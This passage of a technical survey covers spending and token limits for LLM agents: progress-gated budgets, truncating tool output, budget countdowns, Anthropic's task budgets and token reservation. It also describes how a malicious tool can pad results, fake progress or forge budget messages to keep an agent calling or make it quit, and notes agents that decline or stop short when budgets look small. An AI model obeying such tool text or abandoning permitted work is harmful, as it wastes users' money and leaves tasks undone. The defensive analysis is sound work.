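They compared this rule with a fixed cap of $0.10 on 24 workflows, using the model Mistral Small 4 with the other three limits switched off. The agent completed 22 workflows under the progress rule and 13 under the fixed cap. The fixed cap interrupted nine workflows, and the progress rule interrupted none. For 21 workflows, there was a usable result under both rules. Outcomes differed on nine of these, and the agent did better under the progress rule on all nine, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0039).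 The average session cost $0.113 under the progress rule and $0.099 under the fixed cap.

The gap doesn't show that checking progress helped, because the progress rule also allowed up to 60% more spending and the experiment had no group with a fixed cap of $0.16. Agents under that cap could have spent at least as much at every point, so they would presumably have completed about as many workflows. The advantage of checking progress is that a run that achieves nothing stops at about $0.10 instead of $0.16. That saves six cents here, but the same rule could save much more on a task with a budget of hundreds of dollars.

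Caching also affected the result. Each rule went first in half of the workflows, and whichever went second could benefit from text the provider had already stored. The fixed cap completed 4 of 12 workflows when it went first and 9 of 12 when it went second. The progress rule completed 11 of 12 in either position. The fixed cap had gone first in eight of the nine workflows that only the progress rule completed. The $0.10 cap was evidently so close to the normal cost of these tasks that a modest discount from caching decided whether many of them finished.

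In this experiment, the host judged progress. It had a list of milestones in a fixed order and the exact facts that the correct answer should contain, and it ignored any claim of progress by the model or a tool. A malicious tool therefore couldn't release money by claiming that the work was 70% complete.

A tool server could still return the correct record with a great deal of padding. The agent would reach a real milestone but pay too much for it, and the host would release more money because it checks only whether the agent has advanced, not whether the advance was worth the price. The final cap limits this loss, apart from any amount by which the last call exceeds it.

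Outside an experiment, the host rarely knows the answer in advance. Zhang and colleagues leave developers to define evidence of progress for each task. A coding agent's host could count how many tests pass, as long as the agent can't edit the tests. For an open-ended research question, an agent or a tool can easily inflate the obvious measures, such as the number of sources consulted or pages written. A budget tied to progress is therefore most useful where someone can check intermediate results independently, and a fixed cap is safer elsewhere.

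### How common such limits are

To find out whether developers already use similar limits, Zhang and colleagues searched the source code of 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and the software that carries their messages. They looked for code patterns that suggest any of the four kinds of limit. Only 71 repositories, or 1.9%, had any. Of these, 67 had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four. A manual check of 20 repositories with a match and 20 without confirmed the automatic result in every case.

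The scan is limited evidence about users' exposure because it covered servers and transport software, while the four limits belong in the host. A well-protected host may connect to servers that have no limits of their own, and a limit inside a malicious server would be worthless because the attacker could remove it. The scan does imply that a host can't rely on the servers it connects to for protection. Khan's catalogue, which reports missing and broken budget features, is better evidence about hosts.

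Zhang and colleagues have withheld their code and data because of the risk of misuse, so nobody else can yet repeat these experiments from published materials. They notified the affected model providers and framework maintainers, who were still reviewing the reports when the paper appeared.

Security guidance has begun to treat cost as a risk in its own right. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks the ten most important for applications built on language models. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the last entry on the previous list, already included denial of wallet, which it described as a high volume of operations that exploits pay-per-use pricing. Its fifteen countermeasures included limits on requests, timeouts and a maximum number of actions, but no explicit cap on spending.

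OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. Invicti, a security vendor, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that Unbounded Consumption has risen from tenth to sixth place. The entry now emphasises that an attacker can cause expensive computation while spending almost nothing, including through connected MCP tools. It recommends controls that count tokens, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for individual agents, and no longer treats a limit on the number of requests as sufficient.

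The higher rank doesn't show that such attacks have become more frequent. Three quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases. The entry also covers stolen credentials and costly prompts that users send directly, so its rank can't be attributed to malicious tools.

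## Limiting the size of what a tool returns

Even a harmless tool can easily return more text than the model needs, such as a test run's output, a web page or a database listing. The compression described in the previous section shortens results already in the history, but a host can also limit a result before it enters the context. The host can cut the result short, show only the beginning and end, store it in a file that the agent can search, or give the model a short name for data that only other tools will read.

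Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite that prints 5,000 lines of 80 characters. That is 400,000 characters, or about 100,000 tokens at four characters per token. One test fails, with its error message on line 2,900 and its name in the last few lines of the log. Without a limit, the whole log enters the context and adds 40 cents to the cost of every later call at Claude Opus 5.5's price, or 2 cents if the provider has cached it.

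### Cutting the result

The simplest rule is to keep the first part of the output and discard the rest. Cutting the output at 100,000 characters leaves the first 1,250 lines, about 25,000 tokens. Those lines contain neither the error message nor the name of the failed test. If the host doesn't mark the output as truncated, the model could reasonably conclude that every test passed.

A notice that text is missing makes this mistake less likely, and the model can then try a narrower command. But rerunning the tests takes time, and some results are impossible to reproduce. A web page may have changed, and repeating a command that sent an email could send it again.

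### Showing the beginning and the end

Many programs print their conclusions last, so a host can keep the beginning and end of a result and leave out the middle. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a coding agent that does this with results of 10,000 characters or more. The model receives the first and last 5,000 characters, the number of characters omitted, and advice to try a command that produces less output.

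Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, give the rule as a formula. Their agents write Python code to search large networks of products, papers or drugs. If y is the output of a command, |y| its length and B the limit, the model sees

view(y) = y, if |y| ≤ B

view(y) = head(y) + n + tail(y), if |y| > B.

Here the plus signs join pieces of text, and n is a notice that gives the output's full size and the path of the file where the host saved all of it. The limit is 18,000 bytes or 1,800 lines, and each end gets at most half of that. For the test log, the model sees about 112 lines from each end, or 4,500 tokens plus the notice. These lines show which test failed but not why, and the model can search the saved file for the error message without running the tests again.

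The limit is 18,000 characters because another part of the same host cuts results at 20,000, and with a higher limit that second cut could have removed the notice or the tail. Bai and colleagues didn't test the rule separately, so their agents' good search results are not evidence for it.

### Storing the result in a file

A host that saves the full output can show the agent much less of it. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as email and online shops, still shows a lot, cutting results only at 100,000 characters. Its host keeps the original, which the agent can search or read in pages of 10,000 characters. The test log would fill 40 such pages, and a search for "failed" would lead the agent to page 24.

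*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, which writes any output over 8,000 characters to a file and gives the model a 500-character preview and the file's path. A long test log then takes up perhaps 200 tokens, but the preview alone is unlikely to answer any question about it. The same threshold applies when the agent reads the file, so a request for the whole file would return another preview. OpenDev therefore adds a hint. If the agent can delegate, the hint suggests giving the file to a subagent, which keeps the text out of the main agent's context, though the subagent's tokens still cost money. Otherwise, it suggests searching the file in parts.

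Bui, a developer describing his own system, reports that adding the threshold extended typical sessions from 15–20 turns to 30–40 before the context overflowed, but he offers no experiment to support this. The figures describe how long a session can last, not how many calls a task needs. If the context grows half as fast, the agent reads roughly half as much input over a task of fixed length. If the session continues until the window is full, the agent reads about twice as much in total because there are twice as many turns.

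A preview is more useful if it describes the whole file. *LCM* (2026) replaces large files with an identifier, a path and a summary. The summary lists the fields in structured data and the functions in program code. A language model writes the summary for ordinary text, so a model still has to read the text once.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found only two practitioners' accounts, from Cursor and Hightouch, and no strong studies that support storing tool output in files. It also warns that terminal output may contain passwords or personal information, which would remain in the saved file.

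### Passing a pointer

Sometimes the model only has to pass a result to another tool and doesn't need to read it. In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) give the model a memory pointer, a short path that stands for the stored data. They put a wrapper around each tool. When the model supplies a pointer as an argument, the wrapper fetches the data and runs the original tool on it. If the output is large, the wrapper stores it and returns a new pointer.

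In Labate and colleagues' main example, one tool computes a grid of 2,097,152 numbers that describes a molecule, and another uses the grid to find similar molecules. The conventional method, without pointers, failed as soon as the host tried to send the grid to the model. The agent finished the task when it used pointers, with a reported average of 1,234 tokens over 50 runs. Labate and colleagues estimate that the conventional method would have used 20.8 million tokens before it failed. No widely used model can read that much at once, so the example shows that pointers make the task possible, not that they save 20.8 million tokens in practice.

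They also tested a task that works with or without pointers, listing the ingredients in a safety data sheet. With pointers, the average fell from 6,411 tokens to 842 and the time from 43 seconds to 11. Much of the time saved probably comes from output, because without a pointer the model has to write the document out again as an argument for the next tool. At Opus 5.5's output price, copying out the test log this way would cost $2.

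However, the token counts don't seem to measure billed input. In the molecule run the paper prints in full, four model calls used between 1,576 and 2,857 input tokens each, 9,466 in total. Even the shortest of these prompts is longer than the reported average for an entire run. The averages may leave out instructions and repeated history, so the actual cost saving could be larger or smaller than the sevenfold reduction the paper claims.

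A pointer would work well for the test log if another tool could extract the errors. If the model has to read the error message itself, it needs a way to open part of the stored data, which Labate and colleagues leave to future work.

### Limits in Claude Code and Codex

Two widely used coding agents have limits of this kind. NUI Lab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits* gives Claude Code's default limit for MCP tools as 25,000 tokens per result, with a warning at 10,000. Claude Code has handled results above the limit in different ways. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* quotes an error in which Claude Code refused a result of 25,013 tokens, so the model received none of it because it was 13 tokens over the limit. Anthropic says Claude Code later saved oversized results to disk.

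Since version 2.1.91, the developer of an MCP server can also raise the limit for a particular tool to as much as 500,000 characters. That is about 125,000 tokens, enough for the whole test log. The higher limit helps with results such as database schemas, but it also lets the operator of a malicious server request more room for padding, up to the same maximum.

OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex limits each tool output to 12,000 tokens, though this is an example value for an optional setting, not a stated default. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026), developers can now set a different limit for each MCP tool. His example allows 80,000 tokens for a code search but only 4,000 for a list of chat channels. Bai and colleagues note that Codex also lets the model raise the output limit for an individual call, which makes the limit partly advisory.

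### Long results and accuracy

Long results can also make answers worse. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about results from real web services, such as hotel and flight searches. They combined records to make results of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the results grew, by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large. At 80,000 tokens, the models did better when the relevant record was near the end. Moving it changed accuracy by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large.

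When a question required filtering records or calculating a total, all 15 models did better by writing code to process the data than by answering directly. Ten of them did better without code when they only had to look up a single value. Code worked best when the model could see the full result first, because a description of the fields leaves out details such as the "USD" at the start of every price. If the full result didn't fit, a shortened version was better than none. A preview of a stored file should therefore include some of its data.

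These models are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, the newest closed model in the study, dates from 2025. Newer benchmarks still show a problem, though they don't isolate the effect of result length as cleanly. In the Tool Decathlon, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% to 35% of runs included an overlong tool result, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. *LOCA-bench* (2026) lengthened the description of the agent's environment. Most models scored above 70% at 8,000 tokens, but accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. Models that retrieved more tool output tended to do better, however, so a limit that keeps the agent from finding relevant facts could do more harm than a long context.

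The closest recent test of a size limit is in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026). Its agents answer 200 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator whose output can exceed 800,000 characters. On 37 questions with long outputs, the researchers raised the limit from 100,000 to 500,000 characters for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each answered two fewer questions correctly, and GPT-5.1 answered three more. Differences this small could easily be chance, but input per question rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6.

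### One large result or many small calls

A size limit saves nothing if the agent then requests the rest piece by piece. *LOCA-bench* reports a related effect, in which agents repeated tool calls to recover information that had dropped out of the context. The test log shows how many tokens requesting a result in pieces can use. Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens, the host keeps all results unless stated otherwise, and the model's own output is negligible.

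| How the agent reads the log | Model calls | Total input tokens | Last prompt | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 2 | 104,000 | 102,000 | $0.42 | $0.51 |
| 40 pages, all kept | 41 | 2,132,000 | 102,000 | $8.53 | $0.92 |
| 40 pages, only the latest kept | 41 | 182,000 | 4,500 | $0.73 | $0.53 |
| Search in a saved file | 4 | 11,600 | 4,700 | $0.05 | $0.02 |

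The search in the last row is assumed to return a 200-token preview, then 500 tokens of matching lines, then 2,000 tokens for the hundred lines around the error.

The objection is right about an agent that reads every page, which uses about 20 times as much input as one that reads the whole log at once. Paging uses less input only if the agent can stop within the first seven pages. Caching removes most of the extra cost but not the wait for 41 model calls in a row. If the host drops each page after the next one arrives, the context stays short, but the agent has to remember what it read.

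Searching avoids the problem as long as the agent knows what to look for. It could make 15 unsuccessful searches, each returning 500 tokens, and still have read less than the whole log. The advantage grows if the agent keeps working. Ten more calls would reread at least 1.02 million tokens if the whole log were in the context, and 47,000 if the agent had searched instead. For a question about all the data, such as how many tests took longer than a second, the agent can run a short program on the file and read only the answer. For a task that requires judgement about every line, such as summarising a long interview, the agent has to read all the text, and reading it whole usually uses fewer tokens than paging through it.

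Whether agents search well enough in practice depends on the model. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues compared cutting a result to 100,000 characters and showing both ends with saving it to a file and showing an outline of its sections. The table shows accuracy on all 200 questions and the amount of input on the 45 questions with the longest outputs.

| Model | Accuracy, file and outline | Accuracy, cut result | Input per long question, file and outline | Input per long question, cut result |
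|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | 83.0% | 191,000 | 434,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 83.5% | 193,000 | 546,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 70.0% | 85,000 | 147,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 61.5% | 111,000 | 185,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 63.5% | 101,000 | 109,000 |

The three stronger models used far less input on long outputs and were about as accurate overall, though each got one or two fewer of the 45 long questions right. The two weaker models lost 7.5 and 9.5 percentage points of accuracy overall. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 47.0% to 23.5%. It gave no answer to 150 of the 200 questions, mainly because it used up its 24 steps navigating the file.

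An agent may therefore need a higher step limit when results are stored than when they are returned whole, but the host still needs a limit to bound the run. If each result adds at most 4,600 tokens and the agent makes at most forty model calls with one tool call each, it reads no more than about 3.7 million tokens by the formula for total input given earlier, again excluding what the model writes. If one response can include five tool calls, the results can add five times as much.

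## Telling the model how much budget is left

A limit can end a run before the agent has given an answer, as when Gemini 3 Flash Preview used up its 24 steps looking through stored files. An agent can save a step for its answer only if it knows how many remain, so some hosts and providers report the remaining budget to the model. The report adds a line or two of text per turn and often improves results. It doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the budget, so a cap is still necessary.

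### When a larger allowance makes no difference

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each agent had a search tool and a tool for opening pages, each with its own budget. The basic agent followed ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The host ended the run when either budget ran out, but did not show the model how much was left.

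The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching. In the last row, the host also reported the remaining budget to the model, using a method called Budget Tracker.

| Budget per tool | Model sees balance | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
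| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the budget from 30 to 100 added an average of less than half a search per question, because the agent usually ended the run itself when it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. With a budget of 50, it reached the limit on fewer than 1% of questions.

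On other tasks, an agent may use most of its allowance. Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 500 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Without seeing how many calls it had left, the model solved 36.8% of them with a limit of 50 tool calls, 53.2% with 60 and 63.0% with 70. With the 50-call limit, it used 46 calls on average, so the limit must have cut off many runs.

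### Budget Tracker

Budget Tracker only changes the text that the model receives. At the start, the host explains that each search query or page costs one unit, and it gives advice for four levels of remaining budget:

- At 70% or more, send three to five varied queries at once and open up to two or three pages.
- Between 30% and 70%, send two or three more precise queries and open one or two pages.
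- Between 10% and 30%, send one query and open at most one page, to check a single fact or finish the answer.
- Below 10%, make another call only if it is essential.

After each tool result, the host adds the number of units used and remaining for each tool. The experiments test this count and the advice together, so they can't show which matters more.

With a budget of 100 per tool, Budget Tracker improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) and three benchmarks. The benchmarks were BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions for the Chinese web) and HLE-Search (200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require a search). The gains were small, from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues write that the basic agent's accuracy "barely changes" between budgets of 30 and 100, but the increase is 2.1 points, about the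 same as Budget Tracker's 2.0-point gain for the same model and benchmark.

Telling the model how much budget is left also isn't mainly a way to save money. With a budget of 10, the agent with the tracker cost 31% more than the basic agent, because it searched and read more. It did match the basic agent with a budget of 100, while costing 31% less.

The effect was largest under a tight cap. On the bug-fixing tasks with a cap of 50 calls, Budget Tracker raised the share solved from 36.8% to 55.4%. The number of calls barely changed, and the cost stayed at about 19 cents per task. In simulated customer service with a cap of 10 calls, average success rose from 47.8% to 55.5%. An agent that knows it has five calls left can stop exploring and submit what it has. That probably explains much of the gain on the bug-fixing tasks, where an unsubmitted fix does not count.

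### BATS

Liu and colleagues then built a more elaborate method on top of the tracker, called BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling). It handles a question in six steps:

1. The model sorts the clues in the question into broad ones, which can produce candidate answers, and narrow ones, which are only good for checking a candidate.
2. It writes a plan in the form of a branching checklist. It marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done, and keeps the failed steps so that it doesn't repeat them.
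3. It searches and reads, sees the new balance after each result, and revises the plan.
4. When it proposes an answer, the host has a model check the answer against every clue. The verdict is "success" if all the clues fit and "continue" if a few remain unverified and there is enough budget to pursue them. It is "pivot" if the approach has failed or the budget is too low to rescue it.
5. After a success or a pivot, the host replaces the history with a summary and starts a new attempt with the remaining budget.
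6. When either budget runs out, a model chooses among the verified answers. If there are none, the host returns the latest candidate.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the basic agent. It scored 46.0% instead of 31.5% on BrowseComp-ZH, and 27.0% instead of 20.5% on HLE-Search. BATS also did far more work, averaging 87 searches and 14 pages per BrowseComp question. Each question cost about $1.10, eleven times as much as with the basic agent. A correct answer cost about $4.50 with BATS and $0.79 without it.

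In a fairer comparison, the researchers ran the basic agent repeatedly until it had used the same budget as BATS, then took its most common answer. On a sample of 200 questions, BATS was more accurate at every budget they tested.

On BrowseComp, Budget Tracker alone raises accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Adding planning and verification raises it to 18.7% if the agent stops at its first verified answer, and to 24.6% if the agent spends the leftover budget on further attempts. Reporting the balance directly accounts for roughly a sixth of the total gain, although the planning and verification prompts also refer to the budget. Stopping at the first verified answer is much cheaper. On BrowseComp-ZH, that version reached more than 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while repeated runs of the basic agent needed more than 50 cents for a similar result.

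### Anthropic's task budgets

The developer's host does the counting for Budget Tracker, whereas Anthropic's servers do it for Anthropic's task budgets and insert the countdown into the conversation as a marker. The smallest task budget is 20,000 tokens, and the count includes the model's thinking, its tool requests, the tool results and its final text.

In Anthropic's worked example, a developer allots 100,000 tokens to a security review. Claude uses 5,000 in the first turn to think and request a tool. In the second turn, it reads a 2,800-token result and writes another 4,000 tokens, which leaves 88,200. In the third, it reads 1,200 tokens and writes a 6,000-token report, which leaves 81,000. Over the three turns, the countdown falls by 19,000. The host receives 15,000 tokens of output and sends about 20,800 tokens of input, because it resends the history each time.

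Only the model receives the countdown. The server's responses don't include it, so a host has to add up the usage figures itself to monitor spending. If the host compacts the history, the server can no longer calculate how much the agent has already spent, so the host has to supply the remaining amount. If the host supplies this figure while still sending the full history, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes earlier than it needs to.

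Task budgets are advisory because the server doesn't stop the run when the countdown reaches zero. According to Anthropic, Claude may exceed the budget when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. The documentation doesn't give the frequency or maximum size of these overruns, so a developer can't derive a maximum cost from the budget. The session budget described earlier does halt the run.

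A budget that is too small can lead Claude to decline a task, attempt only a small part of it, or stop early with a partial result. This may happen, for example, if Claude sees a budget of 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take hours. Anthropic recommends that developers first measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget that 99% of those tasks would stay within.

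In June 2026, the feature was in beta for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. It didn't work with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, or in Claude Code. Anthropic has released newer models since then, so the list of supported models may have changed.

### Six problems, one allowance

Knowing the remaining budget is only useful if the model can decide how to use it. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models six problems at once and a single budget for all of them. Each set has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, not labeled by difficulty. There are 50 sets each for mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning.

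The researchers first measured how much each model uses on such sets without a limit, then limited it to 20% or 80% of that amount. In the tool-free setting, the limit is a number of output tokens. The prompt states the limit, and the provider cuts off the response when it reaches it.

In the agentic setting, the model works in a command line and has a limited number of actions. A command counts as one action if it performs any computation, such as running Python, compiling a program or searching a file. Writing a program to a file doesn't use an action, but testing it does, and a command that fails still counts. The host keeps the model informed of how many actions remain. When none are left, the host blocks further computation but still lets the model save its answers. A command counts once however much it computes, so the limit caps the number of actions but not the computing time.

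To find out how good an allocation could be, Wang and colleagues ran every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. Let q₁(b₁) be the success rate on the first problem with budget b₁, and B the total allowance. The best allocation maximises

q₁(b₁) + q₂(b₂) + ... + q₆(b₆), with b₁ + b₂ + ... + b₆ ≤ B.

Some problems may get no budget. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time on a small budget and every time on twice as much, the extra budget might be better used on another problem. With six budget options for each of six problems, a computer can try all 46,656 combinations.

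The table gives the average number of problems solved per set in the agentic setting, followed by the number under the best allocation. Hy-3 is a Tencent model.

| Model | Allowance | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20% | 4.46 of 4.46 | 2.24 of 3.56 | 3.77 of 3.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 4.85 of 5.02 | 4.52 of 5.08 | 5.12 of 5.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 3.64 of 4.96 | 1.92 of 2.00 | 1.80 of 4.92 |
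| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 4.40 of 5.32 | 4.80 of 5.53 | 4.72 of 5.24 |
| Hy-3 | 20% | 1.80 of 3.38 | 1.00 of 3.00 | 1.22 of 3.14 |
| Hy-3 | 80% | 1.56 of 4.16 | 1.38 of 3.56 | 0.80 of 4.32 |

Opus 4.8 usually came close to the best allocation, while in most cases Hy-3 solved fewer than half as many problems as it could have. Across both settings and all six models in the main results, the best allocation did better than the model in 71 of 72 comparisons and equalled it in the other. This standard is demanding because it relies on results the model couldn't have known in advance. It is also the highest of several success rates, each based on only five runs, so luck will sometimes inflate it.

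A simpler baseline does no planning and gives each problem a sixth of the allowance. In the tool-free setting at 80%, it would have beaten three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). The test favors this baseline, because a problem counts as solved if any one of 25 separate runs solved it within that share.

The mistakes depended on how tight the allowance was. At 20%, the agents most often missed a solvable problem because they had spent the allowance on others, which explained 59% of such misses for Opus 4.8 and 66% for GPT-5.5. At 80%, four of the six models most often missed one because they stopped after partial progress. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, although the order was random.

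Wang and colleagues also had the host require three of the models, at the 20% level, to try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. This helped all three with programming, and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2.60 problems to 4.10. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, it hurt more often than it helped. An agent can quickly learn whether a program is worth more effort by running it, but may learn very little from a brief attempt at a proof.

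### Running over and stopping short

Early research on this subject looked at models that reason without tools. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the TALE method, found that models overshoot tight budgets stated in a prompt. Later work suggests that models still judge their own use poorly. Liu and colleagues observed that models often underestimate how much they have used. In R³-Bench's tool-free setting, the cut-off affected later problems more often than earlier ones for every model, even though the prompt had stated the total budget.

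Agents can also stop far too soon. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program it can run but whose code it can't read. The host sent a budget message each time the agent used another tenth of its allowance. At nine tenths, the host told the agent to "FINISH NOW" and warned that it would otherwise submit the latest output.

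With GPT-5.5, one of these agents, which chose each action in a single step from its full history, used only about 18% of its 1,200 model calls. By then it would typically have seen one of the regular messages, though its instructions had also stated the total. Its score stayed near 64% whether its limit was 400 or 1,200 calls.

Dahal and colleagues compared it with their own agent, in which a controller reviews progress, lists options, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the work. With GPT-5.5, this agent's score rose from 64.1% with 400 calls to 71.5% with 1,200. Across the three models they tested, it used between 89% and 101% of the 1,200 calls. It could go slightly over because the host enforced the budget only between rounds of work.

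This shows that an agent can be told it has a large unused budget and still stop. It doesn't measure the effect of the messages, since every agent received them. The controller's instructions for ProgramBench also told it to continue while budget remained if one more assignment would add anything, which may explain part of the difference. Budget Tracker's advice to explore widely while the budget is high could have a similar effect.

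Each round of the controller's planning takes at least four model calls before any work begins. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the agent with the controller scored 56.6%, below the simpler agent's 62.7%.

### Why an advisory budget cannot stop a hostile tool

All of these methods rely on the model to read a number and act on it. The model also reads tool results, which may contain text from an attacker, as in the padding attacks described earlier. If a malicious diagnostic service recommends one more check while plenty of budget remains, the model has no reason to refuse, so it can use its whole budget on useless calls without ever exceeding it.

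A tool could also imitate the budget messages. When Dahal and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex, the host placed each message at the start of the next tool result. A hostile tool could add a similar line showing a larger balance, to keep the agent working, or a false instruction to finish, to make it give up. None of the four sources tests this, and a model might well ignore such a line. Anthropic's marker is harder to interfere with, because the server keeps the count and a tool can't change it. But a tool can still give Claude reasons to continue after the countdown reaches zero, and a task budget doesn't prevent that.

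A model trained to recognise such tricks would fall for them less often, but the developer still wouldn't have a firm limit on the agent's computation and tool calls. To set one, the host needs its own counter, which text from a tool can't influence. The hosts in the BATS and R³-Bench experiments had such a counter, so the advice affected only how well the agent used its budget.

An advisory budget works well with an enforced limit if the budget is slightly smaller. For example, a host could stop the agent at 100 tool calls but tell the model that it has 90. An agent that stays within the budget then has ten calls to spare if it has misjudged how many it needs to finish. If a hostile tool's output leads the agent to continue past the budget, the run still ends at 100 calls. The agent doesn't finish in an orderly way, but the user pays for at most ten extra calls.

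## Reserving tokens before each call

A host can stop an agent at exactly 100 tool calls, but not at exactly 30,000 tokens, because it doesn't know the length of a response in advance. It can still keep a run strictly within a token cap by reserving, before each call, the most tokens that call could use. This is the input length, which the host can count before sending the input, plus the maximum output length, which the host sets.

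### Five calls on a ledger

Suppose a run has a cap of 30,000 tokens and a maximum output of 4,000 tokens per call. The first input is 2,000 tokens, each later input is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before, and the model writes 500 tokens each time. One host adds up the tokens after each call and allows another call if the total is below the cap. Before sending each call, a second host reserves the most tokens that call could use.

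| Call | Used so far | Largest possible use | Actual use | Host that counts afterwards | Host that reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,000 | 2,500 | Sends | Sends |
| 2 | 2,500 | 8,000 | 4,500 | Sends | Sends |
| 3 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 6,500 | Sends | Sends |
| 4 | 13,500 | 12,000 | 8,500 | Sends | Sends |
| 5 | 22,000 | 14,000 | 10,500 | Sends, ends at 32,500 | Refuses, ends at 22,000 |

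Before the fifth call, the first host checks the total, which is 22,000 tokens, and sends the call. The run ends 2,500 tokens over the cap, and would have ended 6,000 over if the model had written the full 4,000. The second host adds the call's largest possible use to the total, gets 36,000, and does not send the call.

After each call, the second host replaces the reserved amount with the number of tokens actually used, which is called settlement. For the fourth call, the host reserves 12,000 tokens, the model uses 8,500, and the host returns 3,500 to the budget. Without settlement, the first three reservations would have taken up 24,000 tokens, and the host would have refused the fourth call too.

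If an agent's token count is updated only after each call, the total can exceed the cap by almost the full size of the last call, which is usually the largest because the history has been growing. If the agent makes several calls at once, each of them can add to the excess.

Reserving tokens can, however, make the host refuse a call that would have fit under the cap. With a cap of 33,000 tokens, the fifth call would have brought the total to 32,500, but the host would still have refused it. If the maximum output had been 1,000 tokens, the host would have reserved only 11,000 and allowed the call. Setting the maximum closer to what the model actually writes leaves less of the budget unused, but a maximum that is too low cuts answers short.

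### A fixed graph of subtasks

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents BA-Agent, a complete defence built around reservation. It is designed to counter attacks through tools, such as padded results and false error messages. The attacker controls what the tools return but can't alter the host or get around the gateway.

Before a run starts, the host loads a graph of subtasks that matches the kind of task. If a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes, the subtasks might be to identify the customer, find the order, check that it qualifies and record the exchange. Each subtask is a node with its own objective, permitted tools and token account, and the links between nodes determine which must come first. The agent can plan freely within a node but can't add nodes, because each new one would come with additional tokens.

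A node is complete only when the host has confirmed the result in the business's records. In the example, the order database must show the exchange. The host then issues a certificate that unlocks the next node. No model takes part in this decision, so neither the agent's claim of success nor the word "completed" in a tool result has any effect.

When a node is complete, the host also drops that node's dialogue from the context. It passes on a short record of facts, which it assembles from structured fields by fixed rules, so padding from one node doesn't reach the next. If the facts exceed the length limit, the host has to reject the record or follow a set procedure for exceptions. It may not cut the text to fit, because the missing part could describe an unfinished obligation to the customer.

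### One allotment per node

Each node receives tokens only once. An agent that retries, restarts or changes its plan has to continue with what is left.

To decide how large the allotment should be, Chen and colleagues measured how many tokens nodes need in runs without an attack. A node needs more than it uses, because the host must be able to reserve the full amount before every call. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the tokens that successive calls use, and q₁, q₂ and so on the reservations, then the smallest sufficient allotment is

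Y = the largest value of (c₁ + ... + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ) over all calls j.

For the five calls in the table, Y is 36,000, although they use only 32,500. The researchers then derived a single figure for each combination of model and type of business:

1. For each training task, take the largest Y among its nodes.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these values as a baseline.
3. Divide the training tasks into five groups. Compute the baseline from four groups at a time, and record how far each task in the fifth group lies above or below it.
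4. Sort these n differences and add the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, to the baseline.

When a node starts, the host takes this figure or the node's first reservation, whichever is larger, and adds 2%. If the budget can't cover the result, the host suspends ordinary work instead of granting a smaller amount. The last two steps of the calibration guard against a baseline that fits the training tasks too closely. Chen and colleagues note that these steps don't guarantee any particular share of future nodes will fit.

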